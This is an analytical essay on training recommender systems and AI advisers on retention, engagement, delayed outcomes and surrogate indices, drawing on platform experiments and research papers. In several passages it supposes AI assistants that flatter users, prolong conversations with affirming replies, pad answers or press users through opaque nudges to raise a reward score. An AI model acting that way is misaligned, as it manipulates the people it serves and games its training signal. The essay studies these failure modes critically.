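A job seeker who finds work has little reason to keep visiting a job site, so a site that trains on return visits would count her as a failure. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) describes an experiment in late 2025 that used a measure with this flaw. Wantedly, a Japanese job-matching platform, gave more exposure to candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages from recruiters, because they were the most likely to stop using the site. The main outcome was whether people who had logged in during the previous four weeks did so again during the four-week test, so those who stopped logging in counted as lost whether they had found a job or given up.

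The odds of losing a user were about 4% lower in the test group, but with some 20,000 users in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance (p = .128). Wantedly would need roughly 70,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Retention is easy to collect, and it reflects a choice people make after they have had time to think. Most experience with training on retention comes from recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts or products each user sees.

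### How a return visit becomes a reward

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, was one of the first platforms to train directly on return visits. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, explain the method. Each time a user requests more videos, eight models predict how she will react to each candidate, such as whether she will watch to the end, like it or comment. The system gives each prediction a weight and adds them up:

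score = w₁ × prediction 1 + w₂ × prediction 2 + … + w₈ × prediction 8

It then shows her the six videos with the highest scores. Training changes the weights, which can differ between users and between moments.

The return time T is the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. Training looks for the weights that minimise

T₁ + γ · T₂ + γ² · T₃ + …

where γ is 0.95, so later gaps count slightly less. Because each return time arrives only after the session has ended, a separate network learns to estimate the total from any point within a session. Training can then credit or blame choices made early in a visit.

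News events and habit also affect when people come back. To reduce this noise, Cai and colleagues trained another model to predict the probability that a user will return soon, meaning before a cut-off by which 60% of return visits have happened. The system then scores each visit as

actual return time ÷ ((1 − probability of returning soon) × cut-off)

with a maximum of 3. Suppose the cut-off is 20 hours. A user with a 50% chance of returning soon has a divisor of 10 hours, so she scores 1.5 if she comes back after 15. A heavier user with a 90% chance has a divisor of 2 hours, and also scores 1.5 if he comes back after 3. Lower scores are better, so the system treats these two visits as equally disappointing.

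A user's return time is known only hours or days later, which makes training slow and unstable. Cai and colleagues therefore kept an immediate reward for watch time and interactions, and gave it the same weight in the training formula as the return time. Their system was built for retention but was still partly trained on engagement, meaning what users do during a visit.

After about 100 days, users of the new system opened the app 0.45% more often than users of a system tuned by a standard method. Daily users were up by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%. These gains are tiny, but Kuaishou has so many users that it can detect a change in retention of 0.01%.

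### What platforms do now

Pinterest, where people browse and save images, currently pursues retention less directly. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour during a visit that predicts whether people will keep coming back. They took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and tried to predict which of them would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% were. People who saved images or explored related ones in depth were more likely to become this active. People who skimmed many topics were less likely to, after the researchers allowed for how much each person had seen.

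Pinterest now rewards deep exploration and engagement with new interests, and penalises images that people open and then close almost immediately. It uses these rewards in its home feed, search results, related images and notifications. In one test, rewarding deeper sessions raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%.

Pinterest first applied the penalty to images that users closed in under a second. Results for the home feed as a whole improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less. Pinterest then halved the cut-off for those users, and activity rose in both groups. Training an adviser on average retention could cause a similar problem, because the average can hide losses among people who need advice only occasionally.

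Another Pinterest test, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), rewarded images that people would save and come back to. With about 12 million users in each group, time spent per user rose by 0.39%, but the number of people using the service barely changed. Some companies consider retention before a person has joined. *Break the Inaccessible Boundary* (2026) describes how a short-video platform predicts how likely someone is to keep using the app and uses that prediction when bidding for advertising space.

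### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A company that cared only about its users' welfare could still fail them by training on engagement. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a model of a person with two selves to show how this can happen.

The user views items one after another. Her reflective self gets an average value v from each item while she is interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she is still interested with probability q. Each item also hooks her impulsive self with probability p, in which case she moves on to the next one without thinking. Her reflective self can decide to leave only when an item fails to hook her.

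Her visit therefore has two parts. She first views 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. She then views another p/(1 − p) items out of impulse, and each of these costs her W. Adding the parts together gives

value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of the visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It anticipates the impulsive part and stays away if the visit has negative value. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1.

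| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0, because she stays away |

The second and third rows both double the length of the visit, but one doubles its value and the other halves it. A company that sees only the length can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, engagement rises steadily until the user abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

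Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for users. If each increase in p raised v by the same amount, the value of the visit would peak at about 11.5, with p at 0.55. But a company that maximised the length of visits would push p to about 0.94, where the value falls to zero.

Engagement can be a poor measure of welfare even when nobody acts on impulse. Content may hold a user's interest for longer but give her less value per item, as when a series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. An adviser could similarly spread one answer over a dozen messages. But Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very hard to put down and all of it has similar value.

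### What a decision to return reveals

In this model, return visits are better evidence than long visits because the reflective self decides whether to return. Suppose the value of users' alternatives is spread evenly from 1 to 3 per item. With the content in the first row of the table, every user visits and views 5 items. With the content in the third row, only a quarter of users still visit, but they view 10 items each. A company that looked only at its visitors would think engagement had doubled, although the average across all its original users had fallen from 5 items to 2.5.

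A return visit shows only that the user expected it to be better than her alternative, not how much better. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they wanted to spend and comparing this with how much they did spend. The gap is an estimate of how much of the visit was impulsive. A small gap would be a poor thing to reward on its own, though, because a service that nobody uses causes no regret about wasted time.

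### The effort of steering an algorithm

Users might also correct a system themselves by ignoring what doesn't serve them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile.

In Shirali's model, an algorithm that maximises engagement can suggest a tempting item or a more valuable one. The user's reflective self decides whether to accept each suggestion, and her impulsive self decides how long she stays with it. If the tempting item holds her for 20 minutes and the valuable one for 10, she has to refuse the tempting item more than half the time before suggesting the valuable one produces more engagement. If many other users like the tempting item, the algorithm will suggest it by default, and she has to refuse it every time to show that she is different.

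Each refusal costs her whatever the tempting item was worth. Refusing pays off only if

number of interactions she looks ahead > b / (b − a)

where b is the value of the better item and a is the value of the tempting one. If they are worth 10 and 8, she must look more than 5 interactions ahead. If they are worth 10 and 9.5, the figure is 20, although she then loses less by giving in. Someone who looks less far ahead accepts the tempting item, so the algorithm keeps suggesting it.

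A button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it takes effort, because it lets the user show what she wants without giving up the tempting item so often. The required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5 when the values are 10 and 8, the tempting item holds her twice as long, and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort.

Shirali mentions a therapy chatbot whose affirming replies prolong conversations while delaying progress. Someone who talks to it every week has time to steer it, unlike someone who asks once in ten years whether to sell a retirement fund. The model also assumes that users already know which suggestion serves them better and that the algorithm has information about how users behave. People usually ask for advice because they don't know which suggestion is better, and giving them a button to press wouldn't change that.

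### When longer tests reversed the result

Before 2025, several large companies had found that a product change could raise usage at first and lower it later, or the reverse. Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether seeing poor adverts leads people to ignore adverts in general. An ordinary A/B test can't easily answer this, because it mixes the immediate effect of the new adverts with slower changes in users' habits.

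Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated the effect of users' past experience with adverts from the effect of the adverts they were currently seeing. They showed one group different adverts from the other, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from their earlier experience. To track the change as it happened, they also compared the long-exposed group with users picked afresh each day, who saw the same adverts as that group but had not had months of exposure to them.

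People's willingness to click on adverts rose or fell with the quality of those they had seen. Google then cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

A chatbot company could borrow this design. It could give one group a more flattering assistant for three months, switch all users to the same version, and check whether the first group trusted the assistant more or less than everyone else. The test could still favour the flattering version, because three months is rarely long enough to discover that advice about a pension or a career was bad, whereas a user can tell that an advert was useless seconds after clicking on it.

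After a workshop with staff from seven platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) published *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which gathers public evidence on similar reversals. The first two rows below come from that paper, and the third comes from *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post quoting the company's data scientists.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
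|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer checks on quality, such as penalties for clickbait | After one month, people saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and grown |
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Usage fell | After a year, usage was higher |

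Platforms usually test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so each of these early results could have led to the wrong decision. However, companies choose which reversals to publicise, and we can't tell from these accounts how often a long test confirmed a short one. Some changes cause no early loss. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram substantially reduced its notifications by sending only those likely to make a difference, with no decline in engagement.

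Training on engagement also does not generally drive people away. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds ordered mainly by date. Over three months, these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Platforms that ran longer tests told the workshop that retention stayed lower for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, and that adding quality scores and survey answers can raise it further.

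### Engagement and what people say they want

The later results in the table all still measure use. Evidence on what people want is thinner, and it often suggests that this differs from what they engage with. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, writing in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the platform allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. In a 2022 experiment, Twitter users viewed posts from their own feeds and said whether they wanted more of each kind. Twitter had ranked the feeds by predicted engagement. Users' answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political posts than for others.

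People's well-being may not depend much on how much they use a service. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to give up social media were no less happy afterwards, and some were happier. If those people would otherwise have kept returning, those visits would have been poor evidence that the service was doing them good.

Platforms can ask users whether a post was worth their time and train a model to predict the answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already doing this, but one said that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' real answers. Changes in ranking also rarely affected users' overall satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. Retention is easier to change and measure, so it is tempting to use even where it is a poor guide to welfare.

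### Where advice differs from videos

People who get good advice may no longer need the service. Suppose two specialised assistants each see 100 people with a problem. The better assistant solves it for 80, and the worse one for 30. Within a month, 20% of the people whose problem was solved return with a new question, and 60% of the others return to try again. The better assistant sees 16 + 12 = 28 people again and the worse one sees 6 + 42 = 48, so training on return visits would favour the worse assistant.

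This matters less for a general chatbot, because a user with no more questions about tax may still want help with an email or a recipe. The company could also check whether people return with the same problem or a different one. But a person might raise the same problem again because the first answer helped and she is ready for the next step, so matching topics would not be enough.

People may also return because they have become dependent. The two-selves model doesn't cover this, since it assumes that using a service doesn't change the user, but it does suggest one way dependence could mislead a company. With the content in the fourth row of the first table, a user whose alternative is worth 1.2 stays away, because a visit would leave her 3 units worse off overall. If her alternative falls to 0.9, perhaps because she has stopped confiding in friends, a visit leaves her 1.5 units better off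 and she comes back. The service hasn't improved, and it may have made her alternative worse.

The people most harmed by advice may leave no further data. Kuaishou's system can record a return time only when the user comes back, so a company has to decide what to record for someone who never does. Under Kuaishou's formula, no visit can score worse than 3, however long the user stays away. A client who lost her savings and deleted the app would count no more heavily than one who got bored and left, and the company wouldn't know why either had gone.

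Return visits also come too soon to reflect the results of advice with slow consequences. The client was relieved by the advice to sell and might well have opened the app again the next day. For such advice, early retention is close to an immediate rating that users give by their behaviour. A later measure would be more affected by luck. Vanguard's clients, for example, were more likely to quit after the market fell.

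### What AI companies say about retention

In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". Wang and colleagues at Pinterest, by contrast, treat long visits as a good sign because people whose sessions last more than five minutes come back about two hours sooner than others. Both views could be right for their own product, since browsing images can be an end in itself while asking about a lab result usually isn't.

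OpenAI also watches whether people return, and expects that those it has helped will subscribe "for the long haul". Helping people can conflict with retaining them, because someone who has done what she came for may have no reason to return or keep paying. OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement how it would choose between the two, or whether return visits are part of the training reward.

Retention could shape a model even if developers don't train on it directly. OpenAI's A/B tests measure usage, so whenever the company releases the version that people use more, it selects for whatever brings them back. A chatbot that Meta trains to earn heart reactions may also learn some of what makes people return, since users who gave more hearts were more likely to come back.

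In the same statement, OpenAI announced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. In the two-selves model, a break lets the reflective self decide whether to continue. If many users leave as soon as they see the reminder, they were probably continuing on impulse, whereas if most carry on, they were probably still interested. OpenAI could use these responses to learn whether long conversations serve its users, which it can't learn from return rates alone. But the reminder it published has only two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so a user who wants to stop because the conversation wasn't helping can only close the app.

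## Waiting for outcomes: follow-up ratings, delayed rewards and early predictors

A company that distrusts return visits could wait and reward its assistant for how users' lives turned out. But those outcomes may take years to appear, and much of the result may be luck. Many users will never report what happened, and those who do may not have followed the advice.

### How a later result reaches the advice

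The company first has to store each answer together with the facts available that day, what the user then did and, eventually, the result. Training can then change the chance of giving similar answers in proportion to

result − expected result

Training makes an answer more likely if its result beat expectations and less likely if it fell short. By the time the result is known, the company may have retired the model that gave the answer, so the result is used to train its successor. Researchers call working out how much an action influenced later rewards *credit assignment*. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this requires separating skill from luck.

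One way to remove luck is to set the expected result afterwards, using events that the assistant couldn't influence. If unemployment rises across the country, the company can lower the pay it expects for everyone who asked about changing jobs. Mesnard and colleagues use hindsight this way, but they prevent it from revealing which action the program took, because the adjustment could then hide the action's effect. For example, if the company based the client's expected November wealth on the fact that she held only cash, the cost of selling would look normal.

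This adjustment doesn't help much when the outside event determines which advice turns out better. Suppose the assistant tells half its clients to sell at $160,000 and half to hold. If the market recovers, the holders have $200,000 and the average across all clients is $180,000, so "hold" earns a reward of +20 (in thousands) and "sell" earns −20. If the market falls further, the holders have $128,000, so "sell" earns +16 and "hold" earns −16. Even with thousands of training examples, a single market movement determines which advice the assistant learns to give.

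Training also has to assign credit to the right part of a conversation. *TRACE* (2026) describes methods that pass a delayed reward back to the decisions that made the final outcome predictable. If the client's assistant never asked when she needed the money, most of the blame might belong to that omission rather than to the closing recommendation.

When a training method can't link a reward to actions taken much earlier, the program it trains may learn to favor a worse reward that arrives sooner. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests this with a task of 100 steps. On one branch, the program earns a reward only if its final action is right. On the other, it has a 50% chance of a reward near the start, whatever it does. The first branch is worth twice as much to a program that plays it well, but programs trained with methods that couldn't make the link chose the second. An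 assistant trained partly on quick approval and partly on distant results could likewise learn to favor approval over better results later.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a language model could read a user's later messages and trace the results to earlier advice. In the study, models ran the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. In 323 of the runs, by nine leading models, customers who received short deliveries ordered less in the following weeks. The models connected in writing the falling orders to their own short deliveries in 21.4% of these runs, and in only 3.7% did they then protect every customer within three days. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, attributed the fall to outside demand on day 33 and changed course on day 71.

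Some models had protected their customers from the start, so there was less to notice. But the models had complete sales records, while a chatbot company usually has only what users choose to mention.

### Ninety years of returns

Suppose one assistant recommends keeping 80% of a portfolio in stocks and another recommends 50%, and they are otherwise identical. Each year, the returns of their clients differ by

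0.3 × (stock return − safe return)

Assume that stocks beat safe assets by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The gap between the two groups then averages 1.5 points a year, with a standard deviation of 5.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level, the company needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (5.1 / 1.5)² years

which is about 90. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 0.3 cancels out, so comparing a portfolio of only stocks with one of only safe assets would take just as long.

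Adding clients doesn't shorten the wait, because they all share one market. With a million clients, the company would know each year's gap almost exactly but would still have only one gap per year. With the 7-point premium and 20-point standard deviation from the earlier robo-adviser example, the wait is shorter but still about 64 years.

If the company didn't wait and instead rewarded the assistant whose clients had earned more, it would often choose the one with the lower average return. Assuming returns are normally distributed and independent from year to year, it would make this mistake 38% of the time after one year and 18% of the time after ten. Even if it chose correctly, it would learn only which portfolio earns more on average, and a client who needs her money soon may be better off with the other one.

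Long market records are therefore a better guide to how much to hold in stocks than the clients' own results. Clients' results are more useful for learning what varies from person to person. Suppose 10% of one assistant's clients sell everything during a market fall, compared with 8% of the other's. If clients decide independently, the company needs about 3,200 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a single market fall could be enough. Differences in fees are even easier to detect, since fees appear on the first statement.

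Medical results are also mostly independent, because one user's tumour doesn't make another's more likely. If one assistant misses a serious illness in 2% of users and another in 1.5%, about 11,000 users of each would be enough to detect the difference. Careers fall in between, since a recession affects many users at once but a bad manager affects only a few.

### Users who never report back

Missing survey answers can make the worse assistant look better. Suppose one assistant's advice turns out well for 60% of its users. Half of those users answer a later survey, but only a fifth of the others do, perhaps because they blame themselves. The company receives 30 good reports for every 8 bad ones, a success rate of 79%. A second assistant's advice turns out well for 70% of its users, and half of them answer whether the advice turned out well or badly. Its measured success rate is 70%, so the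 company rewards the first assistant.

Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, distinguishes between reasons an outcome may be missing from the data. The result may not have arrived yet, which does little harm if the users with results are a random sample. Whether the company sees a result may also depend on what happened to the user, as in the example above. In other cases there is no result to collect, such as a user's satisfaction with a job she never took.

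That last problem remains even if everyone answers the survey. Suppose an assistant discourages people from accepting any job that isn't perfect. The few who accept one will be very satisfied, and the survey will leave out those still looking for work. Chen recommends choosing an outcome that exists for everyone, such as income, with people who earn nothing counted as zero. For career advice, a company could ask every user how satisfied they are with life, whether or not they changed jobs.

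The company could also choose a small random sample of users when they first ask for advice, and spend most of its follow-up budget on reaching them. Surveying a thousand random users and hearing back from 90% would usually be more informative than surveying a hundred thousand and hearing back from 5%.

### Advice that users ignore or half follow

A doctor can prescribe a drug without the patient taking it. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (2017) treats the choice of a treatment in such cases as only an intention to treat. Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, argues that a developer must therefore decide whether the system should learn the value of recommending an action, given what people do after hearing the recommendation, or the value of the action itself if everyone took it.

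The two can rank the same advice differently. Suppose people who don't follow the advice get no benefit from it, and those who do follow it are otherwise like everyone else.

| Advice | Users who follow it | Benefit if followed | Average benefit of recommending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict diet | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| A daily walk | 70% | 4 | 2.8 |

If a company trains its assistant on the results of everyone it advised, the assistant will learn to recommend the walk, but if the company counts only people who followed the advice, the assistant will learn to recommend the diet. The assistant can't make people follow its advice, so the average benefit across everyone advised is usually the better target. Counting only followers can also make the diet look more effective than it is, because people who can stick to a strict diet might have done well anyway.

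Della Penna also proves that recommending can sometimes do better than taking control. In his example, each of two treatments is equally likely to be right for a patient, and only the clinician can tell which one is. Recommending that the clinician use their judgement therefore leads to the right treatment every time, while imposing a fixed treatment does so only half the time. Users also know things about their own lives that an assistant doesn't, so advice that leaves them room to decide may produce better results than telling them what to choose, even though immediate ratings could still favour the latter.

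An assistant rewarded for the results of its recommendations could raise its score by pressing people harder to follow them. Della Penna notes that people may not want a system to improve their outcomes through opaque nudges. They may prefer advice they can understand and contest.

When few people follow advice, its effect also becomes harder to detect. If a fifth of users follow it, the average difference between two groups shrinks to a fifth of what it would be if everyone did, and the company needs 25 times as many users to detect it. Asking users whether they followed the advice helps, but often they followed only part of it. One participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues used a chatbot's travel plan to choose sights and hotels, but changed the schedule and checked prices elsewhere.

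### Asking again after a related event

The browser extension in that study, BITE, is designed to time the second rating better than a fixed survey date would. A language model sorts each chatbot conversation into one of nine topics, and a pop-up asks for a first rating. BITE then monitors the user's Gmail. When she opens an email on the same topic, it compares the words in the email with those in the conversation. If more than half of all the distinct words in the two texts appear in both, BITE shows her the old conversation and asks whether it influenced her decision and whether she would now rate it differently.

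This rule needs little enough computation to run on the user's own computer, but it must miss many outcomes. An email with 100 different words can't match a conversation with 300, because the overlap can't exceed a third. A user who acts on advice without receiving an email gets no second prompt, and BITE doesn't record conversations on a phone. An email also doesn't prove that the user acted, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat it only as a sign that something related may have happened.

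The eight participants gave second ratings for 71 of the 182 conversations that BITE recorded. When their trust changed, it mostly fell (p = .045). Relevance ratings changed more often, in 54 cases, but rose in 18 of them. The researchers tested five qualities and report no correction for multiple tests. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below .05. A standard correction would require a value below .01, so the fall in trust is only suggestive.

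The study shows that a company could collect second ratings during ordinary use, and that at least some people revise their opinions for good reasons. It can't show how often this happens among users in general, or whether the second ratings are more accurate. Nobody checked most of the answers against an objective result, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept that hindsight bias could explain some of the changes. The study also had no comparison group that gave a second rating after the same delay without a related event. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, because ratings that start near the top of a five-point scale have more room to fall than to rise.

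The nine topics included job applications and fitness but not money or illness. BITE is therefore better evidence about how to collect delayed ratings than about how people come to feel about financial or medical advice. A larger study could randomly assign each user to be asked either after a related event or after an equal delay without one. It could also have experts judge the original answers.

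### Predicting the distant result from early ones

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used to predict an outcome that will be known only much later. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size to predict survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They begin with people whose early measurements and final outcomes are both available, and estimate

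index = average final outcome of people with the same early measurements and background

They then calculate this index for everyone in a new experiment whose final outcomes haven't arrived:

estimated long-term effect = average index with the new treatment − average index without it

In the simplest case, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight in predicting the final outcome, then adding the results.

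The method requires the new treatment to be assigned at random, or as good as random given people's backgrounds. It also requires *surrogacy*, which means that once we know a person's early measurements and background, knowing which treatment she received doesn't help us predict her final outcome. The treatment's whole effect must therefore pass through the early measurements. Finally, the method requires *comparability*, which means that the early measurements predict the outcome equally well in the old data and in the new experiment.

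Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside Riverside's later results and estimated the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places that had run the programme. They compared the index with a simple forecast that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

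| Data used | Simple forecast | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After 18 months, the simple forecast was nearly twice the true effect because the programme's benefits later faded. The index came close to the true effect, apparently because data on people elsewhere had already shown how much early employment tends to last. This is encouraging for career advice, although the programme helped people find any job, and that is easier to score than advice on whether an accountant should leave a good job.

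The success also depended on assumptions that the company couldn't check without waiting. With the full nine years of data, Athey and colleagues found no sign that surrogacy failed at 18 months. Comparability did fail, but by only about one percentage point. Without assuming surrogacy, the 18-month data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

### Why flattery breaks the prediction

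Suppose that among past users of an assistant, each extra star in the one-week rating was associated with 2 more units of benefit over ten years. A new, more flattering version raises the average rating by half a star, so the index predicts a gain of 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit. But the extra stars come from praise that encourages decisions that reduce users' benefit by 4 units on average, so the prediction is off by 5 units and has the wrong sign.

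Surrogacy fails here because users who gave five stars to one version can have different later outcomes, on average, from users who gave five stars to another. Data from more users would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases when adverts are informative, but clickbait adverts attract clicks from people who don't want the product. They suggest also measuring time spent on the seller's website, which would reduce the error. For advice, a company could also record whether the user understood the risks, sought a second opinion and carried out the plan.

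A longer list of measurements gives less protection once the company trains on the index instead of only using it to compare a few finished versions, because training favours any reply that raises the index, whether or not it helps the user. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from 15 online platforms, discussed the same problem. In one participant's example, a company finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 activity rises but no longer predicts day-60 activity.

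For most product changes, early and long-term effects go in the same direction. The workshop's participants agreed that reversals are rare, and Microsoft had searched its own experiments for a statistically clear one and found none. But reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of content. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into rewriting their queries, and only gradually came back less often. Changing the quality of advice seems more like this case than like changing a button or layout.

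Even without flattery, other influences can bias the index. People with secure incomes may give higher ratings and also end up wealthier, which would make ratings seem to affect wealth more than they do. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), hidden common causes such as income security lead to overestimates of long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to account for these hidden causes.

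A company may also fail to notice that its index is wrong. Chen tested the method on an email campaign with 64,000 customers and found that the index misjudged the campaign's effect by 24.9%. A standard warning test, run on many random splits of the data, detected the problem in only 11% of them. The test did detect a similar fault in an advertising experiment with 14 million users. A small company could therefore train on a badly biased index for years without a warning.

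Chen prefers a method that uses predictions for everyone but corrects them with the real outcomes of a random sample:

corrected effect = real effect in the sample + λ × (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how useful the predictions are. For the flattering assistant, suppose λ is 1, the real effect in the sample is −3.8, and the index predicts +1.2 for the sample and +1.0 for everyone. The corrected estimate is −3.8 + (1.0 − 1.2) = −4.0, which is correct even though the index gets the sign wrong. The method is less reliable when the outcome is rare or the sample isn't random, and it still requires waiting for the sample's results.

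### Choosing who gets which advice

An assistant gives different people different advice, so training it on an index that correctly predicts the average outcome can still lead it to help the wrong people. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) shows that when a treatment is in short supply, choosing recipients by a surrogate can be worse than choosing them at random, even if the treatment would improve the surrogate and the final outcome for the same people.

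Suppose an assistant can refer 50 of 100 users to a human adviser. Half of the users are anxious, and a referral raises their satisfaction by 2 points and their long-term benefit by 1 unit. The other half are overconfident, and a referral raises their satisfaction by 1 point and their long-term benefit by 5 units. If the assistant chooses whom to refer by the gain in satisfaction, it refers all the anxious users and produces 50 units of benefit. Referring 50 users at random would produce about 150 units, and referring all the overconfident users would produce 250.

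Rewarding a prediction of a distant outcome, based on early data, can still work better than rewarding the early results directly. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of choosing which customers to target. Choosing them to maximise revenue over the first one to six months didn't detectably improve on what the company was already doing. Choosing them using a surrogate index, which predicts 18-month revenue from early data, worked better.

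At Netflix, the surrogate index was a useful but imperfect guide to which changes to launch. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that the index agreed with the two-month result about 95% of the time. That figure overstates the index's usefulness, because most tests showed no clear effect on either measure. Of the changes the index favoured, 79% also passed the two-month test, and the index identified 65% of all the changes that passed. Two months is also much shorter than the time it takes to judge a pension.

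### Learning while the results arrive

A *bandit* algorithm chooses repeatedly among several options and learns only from the ones it tries. Spotify wanted one to recommend podcasts that people would still be playing two months later, but waiting 60 days for each result left the algorithm with little information about new shows. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that updates its estimates as each day's listening data arrive.

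The method uses complete 60-day records of older shows to estimate how listening on each day relates to listening on the others. It then estimates each new show's long-term value, with a range of uncertainty. Each day's data update the estimate and narrow the range. To choose a show, the algorithm draws a random value from each show's range and picks the show with the highest, so it sometimes tries shows with little data.

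The same calculation could apply to kinds of advice. Suppose that, in past experience, their long-term benefits varied with a standard deviation of 10 units, and one-month results had a correlation of 0.6 with long-term benefit. If a new kind of advice has one-month results one standard deviation above average, its estimated long-term benefit rises to 6 units above average, and the uncertainty falls from 10 units to 8. If the correlation is only 0.1, the estimate rises by 1 unit and the uncertainty barely changes.

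In simulations with real Spotify data, an algorithm that used only whether people returned on the second day kept choosing poor shows. The new method did almost as well as one that had all 60 days of data at once. But without what it had learned from older shows, it did no better than a method that waited for the full result.

Spotify then ran an A/B test that used the estimates to rank podcasts but left out the random draws. The comparison group's system was also designed to increase 60-day listening but could learn only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier. Using partial results raised days of listening per recommendation shown by 7% overall and by more than 50% for new shows. People tried slightly fewer of the recommended podcasts overall, so a company judging by first reactions might have rejected the change.

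Podcasts suit this method because the final result is a count of the days a user listened, so early listening is part of it. But the early results of advice can be almost unrelated to the later ones. A month of stock returns is a very poor predictor of the next ten years, and a user with an undetected tumour may feel well for months. The method also needs complete past records, and a new assistant has none for outcomes that take a decade.

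### What becomes visible and when

The delay differs by field, and so does the kind of evidence that arrives along the way.

| Time after the advice | Finance | Medicine | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Trades, fees, how widely the money is spread | Whether the user saw a doctor, whether a mild symptom cleared up | Applications, perhaps an interview |
| One year | Savings, debts, whether she sold during a market fall | Diagnoses, hospital stays, side effects | Whether she was hired and stayed, pay, satisfaction |
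| Ten years | Wealth compared with her goal, still with much market luck | Survival, lasting disability, regret over treatment | Earnings and skills, but not how the rejected job would have gone |

The first row mostly records what users did, which is enough to detect some plain mistakes, such as an expensive fund or a failure to send someone to hospital. In medicine, one-year results can be very informative, because many illnesses become apparent by then and patients' results are largely independent of one another. In finance, one-year results show whether a client kept to her plan, but they reveal almost nothing about whether she held the right amount in stocks. The job-training study supports using 18 months of employment data to predict nine years of employment, but it didn't measure whether people found their work worthwhile.

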